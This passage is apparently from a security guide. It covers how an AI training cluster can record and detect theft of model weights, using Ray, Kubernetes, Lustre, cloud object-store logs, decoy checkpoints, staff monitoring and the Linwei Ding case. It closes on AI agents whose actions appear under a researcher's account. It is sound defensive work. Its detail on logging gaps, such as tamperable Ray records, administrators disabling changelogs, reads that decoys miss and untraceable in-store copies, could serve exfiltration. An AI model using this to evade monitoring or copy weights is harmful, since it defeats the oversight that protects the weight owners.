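### Ray hides its work inside long-lived pods

A Ray cluster has one head node and any number of worker nodes. The head node runs the cluster's control service and a web dashboard that also accepts jobs, by default on port 8265. A user submits a job by sending the dashboard a command, such as `python train.py`, which Ray runs as the job's main program, the driver. The driver creates tasks, which are stateless functions, and actors, which are processes that keep their state between calls. Ray distributes both over the workers.

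On Kubernetes, KubeRay runs each Ray node, head or worker, as one pod. Suppose it starts 1,025 pods on Monday, one for the head and one on each of the 1,024 compute nodes, and researchers run half a million tasks on them by Friday. The Kubernetes audit log records the creation of the pods but none of the tasks. If someone submits the weight-copying job to this Ray cluster at 02:08 on Tuesday, the log doesn't record the submission, because no new pod starts. Process events show the driver's command but usually not the individual tasks, because Ray runs them in worker processes that it reuses.

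When an engineer runs Ray inside a Slurm job, Slurm's accounting also attributes everything in the job to that engineer, including work that colleagues later submit to the Ray cluster.

Ray keeps more detailed records of its own. The job list gives each job's submission ID, command, status, and start and end times. The command `ray list tasks` returns each task's function name, state, node and worker process, and also its start and end times if the analyst requests detailed output. By default the head node keeps data on at most 100,000 tasks, so after 500,000 tasks it has discarded the data on 400,000. Each node also writes log files, including the output of drivers and workers, under `/tmp/ray`.

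Ray's records are short-lived. Ray keeps task data in the head node's memory, and the log files disappear with the pod unless the operator has mounted persistent storage. The records are also open to tampering. Ray's security guidance states that Ray doesn't isolate jobs in the same cluster from each other or control what individual developers may do there, so anyone who can submit a job can usually run code with the same rights as the process that writes the logs. Running a log agent in each pod to forward the files as Ray writes them helps with both problems. Recent versions of Ray can also send task, actor and job events to an outside address, which preserves more than the head node keeps.

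A better arrangement is to have users submit work as a RayJob, a Kubernetes object that KubeRay turns into a Ray job. The submission then goes through the API server, which records the user, command and time under the sample policy. By default, KubeRay also creates a separate Ray cluster for each RayJob, so each cluster's pods run only one person's work and Kubernetes can isolate the jobs from one another.

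### Ray's history of running without authentication

For years, Ray had no built-in authentication, and anyone who could reach the dashboard's port could run code on the cluster. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, the security firm Bishop Fox discovered this flaw in August 2023, and attackers have exploited it since that September. Its severity score is 9.8 out of 10.

*CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, is marked "Disputed". Anyscale, the company behind Ray, considers the report irrelevant because its documentation restricts Ray to a strictly controlled network. The argument has some force, since Ray is meant to run submitted code and a request from a trusted machine on a closed network is not an attack. But it requires every machine and person on that network to be trustworthy. The example cluster has 300 account holders, one of whom may be involved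 in the case in question. The missing identity is a problem for a security team even on a closed network, because without an identity no log can show who submitted a job.

Many operators also didn't keep Ray on a closed network. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) of Oligo Security described a worldwide campaign that the company had identified that November. The attackers used the disputed flaw to take over Ray clusters and turn them into a self-spreading botnet. Oligo had already reported attacks through the same flaw.

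Ray's developers have since added authentication in stages:

| Ray version | Authentication |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | None built in |
| 2.52.0 (November 2025) | A shared token, off by default |
| 2.55.0 | Kubernetes credentials as an alternative to the shared token |
| 2.59.0 (October 2026) | Token on by default when a script starts a local cluster |
| 2.61 | Token on by default for every cluster |

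VulnCheck issued an advisory against Ray 2.52.0 because token authentication was off unless the operator set `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains a separate flaw that the same release fixed. A malicious web page could make a developer's browser send commands to a copy of Ray on the developer's own machine. CISA added this flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to fix it.

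As of 29 November 2026, the newest Ray release on PyPI, the Python package index, was 2.60.1. A multi-node cluster on that version still runs without authentication unless the operator sets up a token. Older versions remain in wide use. In October, pepy.tech's download statistics page *ray* showed that versions 2.53 to 2.58 made up more than half of the previous quarter's downloads. Those versions support token authentication but leave it off by default. The figures include automated builds, so they are only a rough guide to what clusters run.

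In Ray 2.61, a head node without an authentication token will not start. An operator can still disable authentication, and the head node then logs a warning that anyone who can reach its ports can run code. That warning is worth an alert on any training cluster. Ray's metrics endpoints will also require the token, so after the upgrade Prometheus can't collect metrics from them until the operator gives it the token or exempts the endpoints.

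The token keeps strangers out, but every user and node of a Ray cluster has the same one, so Ray's job list still can't show which of the 300 account holders submitted a job. The token also never expires. Kubernetes credentials, which Ray has accepted since 2.55.0, solve the identification problem by giving each user a separate identity. Where that isn't possible, a proxy in front of the dashboard can require a personal login and log each submission. If users instead reach the dashboard through `kubectl port-forward`, a tunnel that runs through the API server, the audit log records the user's name and when the tunnel opened and closed. An analyst can then match a Ray job to whoever had a tunnel open when it was submitted, but the match is uncertain if two users had tunnels open.

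### The same job in three sets of records

The table compares the records the example job would leave if res117 submitted it to Slurm, to Kubernetes, or to an already running Ray cluster with a shared token. It assumes the Slurm settings and Kubernetes policy described earlier.

| Question | Slurm | Kubernetes | Ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who submitted it? | User name | User name, on the job object | No user name |
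| From which machine? | In the controller's log | Source address | Only in a proxy log or tunnel record |
| What command? | Submission line and script | Image, command and arguments | Driver command |
| On which node? | Node list | Binding record | Node of each task |
| How many GPUs? | GPUs requested and assigned | GPUs requested | GPUs requested by each task or actor |
| When, and how did it end? | Times and exit code | Status records | Times and final status |
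| How much data did it read and send? | Byte totals, if it had the node to itself | No byte totals | No byte totals |
| How long does the record last? | Until someone purges the database | As long as the team keeps the audit log | Until the head node restarts or its pod disappears |
| Who could alter it at the source? | Database administrators | Control-plane administrators | Potentially anyone who can submit a job |

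The size query that found the example job in Slurm's records doesn't work for Kubernetes or Ray, because neither links bytes read to a job. Kubernetes collects network totals for each pod as a metric, but these leave out traffic that bypasses the pod's network connection, such as traffic from a storage mount on the node. On a cluster that runs either system, the team has to get the read volume from the storage servers and match it to a pod by node and time.

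## Recording who read and copied checkpoints

Slurm's byte total for the example job doesn't show which files the job read. Storage systems can record that, but most don't log reads by default because reads greatly outnumber changes.

### How a program saves and loads a checkpoint

When the training processes save their shards, one of them also writes a small index of what each shard contains. The separate 2 TB copy of the 16-bit weights has a simpler layout, here 400 files of 5 GB. To load a model, a program reads the index, opens the shards it needs and copies their contents into GPU memory. The data can take several paths:

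- From a parallel file system, the program opens and reads shards as if they were local files.
- From an object store, it sends web requests. Large objects usually travel in parts, with one request per part.
- From a node-local copy, it reads shards that an earlier step placed on the node's own SSD. The storage servers have a record of that earlier step but not of later reads.
- With a direct transfer, such as NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage, the data goes into GPU memory without passing through the node's main memory. The program still opens the file through the file system, so the open leaves a record. The storage servers also count the bytes, but the operator should check with a test read whether the node's own counters do.

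### Lustre logs opens and bytes on different servers

A Lustre metadata server checks permissions and opens a file, and the client then fetches the data directly from the object storage servers. The metadata server can therefore log the user and the file but not how many bytes the client read. The storage servers count bytes but don't break them down by file.

Lustre's metadata server keeps a log called the changelog. In *Lustre log question(s)*, a 2021 thread on the lustre-devel mailing list, Aurélien Degremont of Amazon explained that the changelog mostly records metadata changes and never records changes to file contents. The changelog originally lacked much of what an auditor needs. Buisson (2017), in *Lustre Audit with Changelogs*, presented patches from the storage company DDN that add the user ID, the client's network address, and records of opens, closes and refused opens.

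Opens are still off by default. These commands turn them on for the metadata target that holds the example cluster's checkpoint folder:

```
# On the management server: tag requests with the Slurm job ID
lctl set_param -P jobid_var=SLURM_JOB_ID
# On the metadata server: register a reader, then add the events
lctl --device train-MDT0001 changelog_register
lctl set_param mdd.train-MDT0001.changelog_mask="+OPEN +CLOSE +NOPEN"
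```

The last setting is lost on restart unless the operator stores it permanently. A scheduled job can open a test file every ten minutes, with an alert if the record doesn't arrive. This detects the lost setting and most other ways the logging can stop.

When the example job opens its first shard, the changelog gains this line:

```
90211846 10OPEN 02:09:05.114208331 2026.09.15 0x1 t=[0x200000bd1:0x4a7:0x0] j=4182907 ef=0x7 u=20117:3004 nid=10.30.7.13@o2ib m=r--
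```

The fields after the date give the file's internal identifier (`t`), the job ID (`j`), the user and group IDs (`u`), the client's address (`nid`) and the mode (`m`), which is read-only here. User 20117 is res117, and the address belongs to node0713. The command `lfs fid2path` turns the identifier into a path, but only while the file exists. Operators regularly delete old checkpoints, so the collector should look up each path as the record arrives.

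Like the user ID, the job ID comes from the client node and needs the same check against Slurm's records. While a user has a file open, Lustre doesn't log further opens of that file by the same user in the same mode, so if res117 has two jobs reading the same shard at once, the changelog may show only one of them.

Lustre's per-job I/O statistics supply the byte counts. Once requests carry a job ID, each storage server keeps totals of the bytes each job reads and writes, and `lctl get_param obdfilter.*.job_stats` prints them. By default, a server discards a job's totals after ten minutes without activity, so a collector has to copy them every minute or so. The read totals for job 4182907 add up to 2 TB across all storage servers, and the changelog lists 400 weight files that the job opened. This is strong evidence that the job read the whole model.

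Buisson also found that reading 10,000 files added 20,000 changelog entries, and he advises reserving 125 bytes for each entry. At that size, the example cluster's saves, deletions of old checkpoints and eight restarts a day come to about 370,000 entries, or 47 MB. But a training dataset of a billion small files would add 250 GB on every pass.

Speed is a bigger concern than space. In Buisson's test, 32 clients saturated the metadata storage, and with auditing on, the changelog file was the bottleneck. He suggests keeping the changelog on a separate device or in memory for metadata-heavy work. The test is small and nine years old, so an operator should repeat it on current hardware. Operators can choose which events to log for each metadata target, so they can log opens on the target for the checkpoints but not on the one for the datasets.

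Lustre keeps changelog entries until every registered reader has cleared them, so if a collector stops working, the entries can eventually fill the metadata storage. Operators can exempt groups of client nodes from auditing, so any change to those exemptions is worth an alert.

### Storage Scale and OneFS

IBM Storage Scale (formerly Spectrum Scale) is another common parallel file system. An administrator can use one command to turn on its file audit logging and set which events to record and how many days to keep them, according to IBM's *mmaudit command*. The log covers every access to the file system, including root access directly on a node, according to IBM's *Introduction to file audit logging*.

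IBM's *JSON attributes in file audit logging* for version 5.0.3 lists events for opening, creating, renaming and closing a file, but not for reading it. Each record names the file's path and the node. An open is weaker evidence than a read because programs open files for many reasons. According to IBM's *File audit logging events' descriptions*, computing a checksum produces an open event, as does running a storage policy that only lists files. If the installed version doesn't put a byte count in the close record, the team can use the file's size as an upper limit on that count and Slurm's byte total as a check.

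IBM's *Requirements, limitations, and support for file audit logging* also lists gaps in version 5.0.5. Nodes running SUSE's enterprise Linux or a non-Linux operating system generate no audit events, and some activity can go unlogged while a node fetches a new password for the logging service. An inventory of the operating systems on nodes that can access the weights shows whether the first gap matters.

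Dell's OneFS, the file system in its PowerScale storage (formerly Isilon), can record who read how much of which file in a single log entry. Dell's *Isilon OneFS* lists extra fields for the close event: the bytes read and written since the file was opened, and the number of reads. On Lustre, getting the same information takes two sources. The OneFS entry contains no Slurm job ID, however, so the analyst has to find the job by user, address and time. NFS version 3, which many Linux clients use to mount such systems, has no open or close operation, so administrators of clusters that use it should confirm with a test read that the byte counts are logged.

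| | Lustre | Storage Scale 5.0 | OneFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | If the operator adds it | Yes | Yes |
| Read | No | No | First read after an open |
| Close | Yes, once opens are on | Yes | Yes |
| Bytes read | Per job, on the storage servers | From other sources, unless the close record has them | Per file, in the close record |
| Link to the job | Job ID | Node and time | User, address and time |

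A few systems log read operations, but their settings affect what they record. On HPE's Ezmeral, an operator sets a "coalesce interval". HPE's *Common Features of Audit Logs for File System, Table, and Stream Operations* gives the example of a program that reads one file three times in six minutes, which produces a single record if the interval is that long. Such a log can show that a user read a shard, but the number of records is a poor measure of how much data the user read.

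### Object-store records

A self-hosted object store such as MinIO or Ceph has its own request log, which the operator must enable. Cloud stores offer several logs with different guarantees. The table compares Amazon's two S3 logs with Google's.

| | S3 server access logs | CloudTrail data events | Google Cloud data access logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Off | Off | Off |
| Delivery | Best effort | Best effort | No guarantee stated |
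| Delay | A few hours | About 5 minutes | "Near real-time" |
| Price | Free, plus storage | $0.10 per 100,000 events, plus storage | $0.50 per GiB after 50 free GiB a month |
| Bytes read | Yes | For some operations | In separate usage logs |
| Limit to one folder | No | Yes | With exclusion filters |

AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that records can arrive late, twice or never, and that the log is "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests." The log is a cheap second source, but a missing record doesn't show that a checkpoint wasn't read or copied. CloudTrail, Amazon's audit service, is the better main record because it names the user or role behind each request and its log files come with a signature check that reveals tampering. AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* lists no such check for server access logs.

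CloudTrail's completeness is less certain. ramimac.me's *A Guide to S3 Logging* calls its delivery reliable, while AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* describes it as best effort. CloudTrail records requests that S3 denies to a valid user, but requests with invalid credentials appear only in the server access logs. When the policy on a private network endpoint blocks a request, the bucket owner receives neither log, so the team needs that network's flow records.

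Operators must explicitly enable Google's data access logs, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*. The logs don't cover public objects, and for some browser downloads they omit the user's email and IP address. Google's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* adds that the email may also be missing when Google refuses a read. Google Cloud describes the logs as near real-time but doesn't give a figure for the delay.

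An alert can stop a copy only if the log records arrive before the copy finishes. Suppose the example job had read the weights from S3 instead of Lustre, starting at 02:09. CloudTrail's first records would arrive at about 02:14. The transfer out began at 02:12:30 and takes at least 27 minutes, so the security team would have about 25 minutes to stop it. Server access logs would probably arrive after the job had ended. Slurm's byte totals would also come too late, because they are complete only when the job ends at 02:44.

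### What the records cost

A thief who reads 2 TB in 8 MiB parts makes about 238,000 requests (2 × 10¹² bytes divided by 8,388,608). Each request produces one event, according to AWS's *CloudTrail log file entries for Amazon S3 and S3 on Outposts*, and recording all of them costs 24 cents at AWS's price. On Google Cloud, the same read adds 0.44 GiB of logs if each entry takes 2 KB. That costs 22 cents at the rate in Google Cloud's *Cloud Logging*, or nothing within the free allowance.

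The number of requests depends on the part size. With 64 MiB parts, the same 2 TB takes only 30,000 requests, so an alert should add up bytes instead of counting log lines. CloudTrail records the bytes for object downloads in the `bytesTransferredOut` field.

Logging the training run's own traffic costs more than logging the theft. If all of that traffic went through S3, saving nearly 90 TB a day would take about 10.6 million requests, and eight restarts that each read the full 12 TB would add 11.4 million. Logging these requests with CloudTrail would cost about $22 a day.

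Logging every read of training data can be expensive. Each pass over a dataset of 5 billion small objects takes 5 billion read requests, which cost $5,000 to log in CloudTrail. Google would charge about $4,600 for the 10 TB of log entries these requests would produce. Packing a thousand samples into each object cuts the CloudTrail cost to $5 a pass, and many training pipelines already do this for speed.

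Records of dataset reads have little value as evidence about the weights. A CloudTrail filter can limit logging to the prefix, or folder path, where the weights are stored. Amazon also sells five-minute summaries, but they don't replace the events, since Amazon charges $0.03 per 100,000 events for them on top of the price of logging the events. Recording reads of the weights costs so little that the low priority NIST's draft overlay gives storage logs is hard to justify for that folder.

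### A test for jobs that read a whole model

For each job, the test divides the bytes read from a checkpoint by the checkpoint's size and, separately, by the job's number of GPUs. The first ratio shows whether the job read the whole model. The second shows whether it had a plausible use for what it read, because a job that loads a model onto its GPUs shouldn't need more bytes per GPU than a GPU can hold. Each GPU in the example cluster has 192 GB of memory.

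On Lustre, a job's total reads include training data, so they can overstate the numerator. The changelog shows which weight files the job opened, and their combined size is the most weight data it could have read without rereading. The per-job statistics give the total it read from the file system. The smaller of these two figures is a safe estimate for the numerator.

```sql
WITH weight_reads AS (
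  SELECT j.sluid, j.username, j.gpus, c.size_bytes,
         LEAST(o.opened_bytes, j.read_bytes) AS bytes_read
  FROM weight_opens o
  JOIN jobs j ON j.sluid = o.sluid
  JOIN checkpoints c ON c.checkpoint_id = o.checkpoint_id
)
SELECT sluid, username,
       1.0 * bytes_read / size_bytes AS share_read,
       bytes_read / NULLIF(gpus, 0) / 1e9 AS gb_per_gpu
FROM weight_reads
WHERE bytes_read >= 0.5 * size_bytes
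  AND bytes_read > 192e9 * gpus;
```

The `weight_opens` table comes from the changelog, with each job ID and time matched to one run of the job. If `read_bytes` comes from the storage servers' statistics, the query works while the job is still running.

| Job | GPUs | Bytes read | Share of checkpoint | Per GPU | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart of the training run | 8,192 | 12 TB | 1.0 | 1.5 GB | No |
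| Evaluation with 16-bit weights | 16 | 2 TB | 1.0 | 125 GB | No |
| Evaluation with weights cut to 8 bits | 8 | 2 TB | 1.0 | 250 GB | Yes |
| Conversion to another file format | 8 | 2 TB | 1.0 | 250 GB | Yes |
| Replication to the object store | 0 | 12 TB | 1.0 | No GPUs | Yes |
| Example case | 8 | 2 TB | 1.0 | 250 GB | Yes |

The test separates the example job from restarts by a factor of about 170, even though both read a complete checkpoint. It can't separate the example job from an 8-bit evaluation, which reads all 2 TB, shrinks the weights to 1 TB as it loads them and fits them onto one node's GPUs. It also can't separate the example job from the conversion job, which reads shards one after another and never holds the whole model in memory.

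If staff run ten 8-bit evaluations and four conversions a day, and the cluster replicates each of its seven daily saves, the test raises 21 alerts a day. Replication always uses the same account, script and destination, so an exemption that requires all three to match removes seven of those alerts. An exemption for the account alone would also cover anyone who obtained its credentials.

For the other 14 alerts, an analyst has to check where the data went. An evaluation writes a few megabytes of results, and a conversion writes about 2 TB back to Lustre. The example job sent 2 TB through the node's Ethernet port, which neither evaluation nor conversion requires.

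The 50 percent threshold doesn't flag researchers who study a few layers of the model, but it also misses someone who reads the model a quarter at a time in separate jobs. Counting the distinct weight files each user has opened over 30 days catches the second case, but it flags everyone who evaluates the model regularly, so it works better as a weekly report than as an alert.

### Reads that the storage records don't attribute or contain

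The user field identifies a person only if the job's credentials do. If 300 people's evaluation jobs all read S3 under one role called "eval-runner", CloudTrail attributes every read to that role. The best remedy is to give each job short-lived credentials that carry the submitter's name, which CloudTrail then records with every request. On Google Cloud, a program can attach up to four labels to a request, such as the job ID and the user, and these appear in the audit entry. The program sets these labels itself, so they may be wrong, and an analyst should check them against the scheduler.

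Cached copies are harder, since a second job that reads the weights from a node's SSD sends nothing to the storage servers. A kernel audit rule on the cache folder records those opens on the node itself:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/local/weights -F perm=r -k weights
```

The collector must copy these records off the node promptly, like the node's other logs. Slurm's epilog can also empty the folder after each job, so the next reader has to go back to shared storage. Data in a Lustre client's memory is a smaller problem because the program still has to open the file. The open appears in the changelog, though the byte count may be too low.

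Backups and replicas are complete copies of the weights under another system's access rules. The backup software reads everything every night, so the security team learns nothing from its reads. The useful record is its restore log, which shows who restored which files and to where. The replica in the object store needs the same read logging as the original. If the backup is encrypted, the key service's log independently records each use of the key.

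Copies made inside the object store warrant a separate alert. S3 and Google Cloud can copy an object from one bucket to another without sending the data through the cluster, so byte counters on the nodes and network ports don't record the copy. The object store still logs the request. Google Cloud logs the read and the write separately, and for some copies the read entry includes the destination bucket. On AWS, the team can search CloudTrail for requests in which the caller's account differs from the bucket owner's.

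Storage administrators can read data directly from the disks, which the changelog doesn't record, and they can turn the changelog off. Process events and session recordings from the storage servers cover both actions, provided that the administrators can't delete them. Lustre also numbers changelog entries in sequence, so a gap means that entries were lost or deleted between the server and the SIEM. Turning off only the recording of file opens leaves no gap, but the scheduled test read then produces no record and the alert fires.

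### Decoy checkpoints

A decoy is a folder that looks like a checkpoint but that no job has a legitimate reason to read. The operator fills a few shards with random numbers and gives the folder an ordinary name, such as the name of a training run that never took place. A single open is then enough to trigger an alert, without thresholds or a history of the user's behavior. On S3, logging access to the decoy's prefix with CloudTrail costs almost nothing.

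Most false alarms come from automatic processes. Backups, virus scanners, checksum jobs and storage policies open every file they find, so the operator has to exclude the decoy from these or exempt them by account and host. The decoy also needs its own folder, because a program that loads every file in a folder of real shards will trip the alert and may then fail on the decoy's random numbers. Only the few people who maintain the alert should know which folders are decoys, because a researcher who finds one will ask colleagues about it.

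Decoys catch people who browse or copy in bulk, such as an intruder with a stolen password who doesn't know which of 60 folders holds the best model. They don't catch someone who already has the right path. In the example case, the job opened only the 400 files of the current model, so a decoy in the next folder would not have triggered an alert. Whoever wrote `eval.py` knew where the model was, which points slightly toward the researcher. But an intruder could have copied the path from one of the researcher's earlier scripts, so the security team still has to find out who was logged in.

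## Recording what administrators and researchers do

To find out who submitted the example job, the security team first checks the log on login02. At 01:52:06 on Tuesday the node accepted an SSH connection for res117 from 10.60.4.18, an address that the company's VPN assigns to staff working from home. The session was still open at 02:08:12, when the job was submitted. The log gives the team an account, an address and a credential, but doesn't establish who was using them.

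### Four levels of monitoring

Staff monitoring ranges from logging one line per login to recording video of someone's screen. The table shows the estimated daily data volume at each level for the example cluster, assuming 20 of its 300 staff are administrators.

| Level | Assumed activity | Data per day |
|---|---|---|
| Login and privilege-change records | 300 staff, 10 sessions each, 10 records of 500 bytes per session | 15 MB |
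| Command logging | 300 staff, 1,000 commands each at 2 KB | 600 MB |
| Session recording through a gateway host | 20 administrators, 4 hours of text each at 1 KB/s | 288 MB |
| Capture on the workstation | 300 staff, 8 hours of screen video each at 25 KB/s | 216 GB |

Text takes so little space that storage is no reason to avoid recording administrators' sessions. The reasons to hold back are legal and human.

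An SSH server logs the account, the source address, the time and the fingerprint of the key. On Linux, administrators usually gain root rights through a tool called sudo, which logs who ran which command as root. With these logs and the records of changes to groups and permissions, the team can prove that someone with a given credential opened a session and gained certain rights. The team can't prove much about what that person did next, because an administrator who opens a root shell with `sudo bash` leaves only one sudo entry, however many commands they run in that shell.

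Command logging covers those commands. It relies on the kernel's process events, and the useful detail here is the login ID. Linux attaches this number to a session when a person logs in, and every process in the session inherits it, even after a switch to root. Two lines in the audit configuration put it to work:

```
--loginuid-immutable
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve,execveat -F euid=0 -F auid>=1000 -F auid!=unset -k root-cmd
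```

The first line stops anyone from changing a login ID once the system has set it. The second records every 64-bit program that a logged-in person runs as root, but skips background services because they have no login ID, so the broader rule for all process starts is still necessary. A maintenance command that starts 30 processes on each of the cluster's 1,084 machines adds 65 MB of logs.

In the example case, process events on login02 show that at 01:55 the user searched the researcher's home folder for old scripts and opened two of them. One contains the path to the weights. An intruder would need to do this, but researchers also look up their own old scripts. The events record file names and programs, but not what appeared on the screen or what the user typed into an editor.

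Administrators must pass through a gateway host, often called a bastion, to reach the management zone. Guo and colleagues recommend such an approved path in the draft overlay and advise sites to keep it separate from the paths ordinary users take. The administrator logs in to the gateway with a personal account and a second factor, and the gateway opens its own connection to the target server. Because the traffic is unencrypted inside the gateway, the gateway can save everything the administrator types and everything the server prints. Root access on the target server does not give the administrator control over that recording.

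The recording doesn't show script actions that print no output. It also misses connections that bypass the gateway, such as those made through a server's management controller or by a cloud provider's own staff. A firewall rule that admits SSH only from the gateway prevents most of these connections, and an alert on any management-server login from an address other than the gateway's detects SSH connections that get past the rule. Inside the cluster, the remaining route is the management controller, which keeps its own login log.

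Twenty administrators produce 80 hours of recordings a day, far more than anyone will watch, so analysts search the text for commands and replay only the sessions around an alert. Guo and colleagues suggest that administrators run their own research jobs from a separate ordinary account. This helps because a root session then always means system administration.

Monitoring software on the workstation is the most intrusive way to record what people do. Everfox's datasheet *EverShield User Activity Monitoring (UAM)* (2025) lists keystrokes, communication channels, application use, processes and removable media. Such software can prove, for example, that someone copied a downloaded file to a USB stick, which no cluster record shows. However, it covers only the computers that run it. In the example case, it would miss the copying because node0713 sends the weights straight out of the cluster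 and they never touch the researcher's laptop.

The laptop's screen-lock times are much less intrusive to record, and they do help. The screen was locked from 23:10 on Monday until 08:35 on Tuesday, so nobody was typing on the laptop when the SSH connection opened. This suggests stolen credentials, though the researcher may own a second computer. If the VPN checks a certificate on each device, its log records which machine connected.

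### User activity monitoring and what Google logged

The US government has a formal standard for this last level. Directive 504 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSSD 504), from February 2014, defines user activity monitoring (UAM) as the technical ability to observe and record what an individual does, at any time and on any device that accesses US government information. The purpose is to detect insider threats and support authorized investigations. NITTF's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, a bulletin from the National Insider Threat Task Force, lists the five capabilities that every executive-branch agency should have at minimum:

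- keystroke monitoring
- full application content, such as email, chat, and data imports and exports
- screen capture
- file shadowing, which tracks a document after its name or location changes
- attribution of the collected data to a specific user

File shadowing suits documents better than model weights. A conversion job writes the weights to new files with different contents, so the link between the original and the copy is the job that read the original and wrote the copy.

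The directive doesn't bind private companies, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, describes what one of them collected. It says that Google logged certain data transfers and employees' file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and required every device on its corporate network to identify itself. Google put badge times, login addresses and second-factor logs into one database, which automated tools and human analysts regularly checked. An alert would go off if an employee's login address and badge-in were in different places.

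That amounts to attribution and part of the monitoring of data exports. The indictment doesn't mention keystroke logging, screen capture or file shadowing at Google. Prosecutors in a trade-secret case have to show that the owner took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, so they had reason to list whatever Google did. The omission suggests that Google didn't use these methods on ordinary staff, though it may have wanted to keep some of them out of a public document.

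### The theft of trade secrets by Linwei Ding

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that lets GPUs run machine-learning jobs efficiently, and the job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents on that subject. The table gives the indictment's account of what he did and when Google found out.

| Date | Event | Google's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 | Ding uploads more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account | Finds out on or after 29 December 2023 |
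| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files to a second personal account | Detects it by 8 December |
| 8 December | He tells an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything | Takes the statement |
| 14 December | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | Doesn't know |
| 26 December | He resigns | Knows |
| About 29 December | Google learns that he has presented a startup to investors in Beijing as its CEO | Locks his laptop and searches his network history |

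The history search turned up the older uploads, so the evidence had been in Google's logs for up to 19 months. The most harmful delay was probably the three weeks after 8 December. Google already knew of an unauthorized upload and the employee involved, which was reason enough to review all the logs for that account. According to the trial evidence in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential AI Technology*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He had already signed the statement by then. An immediate search might have led Google to act before the download.

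If Google had kept network logs for only 12 months, a search on 29 December 2023 would have missed the first seven months of uploads.

Badge records showed Ding at his US office on days when he was in China, and camera footage showed another employee scanning his badge. A badge log proves only where the badge was, so on a sensitive site the team needs a second record, such as video of the entrance, before it relies on the log.

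The U.S. Department of Justice raised the file count to more than 1,000 in a new indictment in February 2025 and added charges of economic espionage. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven for espionage and seven for theft of trade secrets. The theft convictions stand, but Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of espionage in August. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

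On 1 September the judge sentenced Linwei Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* adds that the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for the seriousness of the theft. In October, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding was appealing.

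The logs established what Ding took and when, but the evidence at trial did not establish what he intended for the Chinese government.

### Why research work is hard to monitor

Administrators mostly work from change plans, so a security team can compare what they did with the plan. Researchers have no such plans, and several of their ordinary habits make the records of their work harder to read.

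A notebook is a web page in which a researcher writes code in short blocks called cells and runs them one at a time. All the cells run inside one Python process that may stay open for days, so process events usually don't record them. A small extension can log each cell as it runs, but the researcher can change the extension because it runs inside their own process. Records of file opens on the storage servers are better evidence, and running each notebook as a Slurm job attaches a job ID to those records.

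Interactive debugging makes it harder to keep verifying users' identities. When a training run hangs, engineers log in to its compute nodes and may stay for days. Guo and colleagues note that HPC sites often set no time limit for reauthentication, because a forced check could disrupt the work. The paper recommends tools such as tmux, which keeps programs running after the user disconnects.

Tmux complicates the logs because its shells keep the session number of the login that started it. If a researcher starts tmux at the office on Monday and reconnects from home on Thursday, the kernel records Thursday's commands under Monday's login, and an analyst who looks up the source address finds the office address. Reconnecting with `tmux attach` creates a process event under the new session number, which the analyst can use to find the correct address.

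The login ID also helps show who is using a shared account such as "pretrain", because process events on the login node still carry an engineer's own ID after the engineer switches to that account. Guo and colleagues advise sites to ask for the second factor again at the switch, which creates another record of who made it.

The storage test for jobs that read a whole model also raised 14 alerts a day for legitimate copying by evaluations and format conversions. Even detailed command logs can't show whether a colleague expected a job, so the team needs a record of what people planned to do.

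### Joining access requests to sessions

An access request is a ticket that records who wants to use what, the purpose, the start and end times, and who approved it. The query below takes a table of administrator sessions and of jobs that read a whole model, and lists those that no approval covers.

```sql
SELECT x.access_id, x.person, x.target, x.started
FROM accesses x
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM approvals a
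  WHERE a.person = x.person AND a.target = x.target
    AND a.approver <> a.person
    AND a.valid_from <= x.started
    AND a.valid_until >= COALESCE(x.ended, CURRENT_TIMESTAMP));
```

It does not count requests that people approved for themselves, and it flags sessions that run past their approved time. If staff file requests for 90% of the 14 daily reads, an analyst has one or two a day left to ask about.

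In the example case, res117 had an approved request to evaluate the model from Monday 7 September to Friday 11 September. Nobody removed the account's file permission afterwards, so the job on the 15th could still read the weights, but the query lists it because no approval covers it. If the site relied on the permission alone, the job would count as expected, because the permission has no end date. Short validity periods are the main reason the query can catch such jobs, but they also annoy researchers, who have to file a new request whenever an experiment overruns.

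An approval records a stated purpose, which needs to be checked against what the job did. Converting the model, for example, doesn't explain 2 TB sent through the Ethernet port. Approvers also get tired, and a manager who clicks through a dozen requests in a morning adds little protection. It may be better to require approval only for access to the full set of weights and to the management zone. In an emergency, the site can let an administrator start a session with an incident number instead of waiting for approval, and have a colleague review the recording the next day.

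### Actions by AI agents under staff accounts

An AI agent here is a program in which a language model runs commands to complete a task. If a researcher starts one in a terminal, it inherits the researcher's login ID, keys and permissions, and its actions appear as the researcher's in every record described so far.

This adds a third possibility to the example case. The laptop was locked at 01:52, but an agent can keep working on a locked laptop. If the researcher often leaves agents running overnight under res117, the team can't tell from the account name whether the researcher, a thief or an agent submitted the job. The hours query from the Slurm section wouldn't help either, because an account that submits jobs every night has no unusual hours.

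The remedy is a separate identity for each agent, with a recorded link to the person who launched it:

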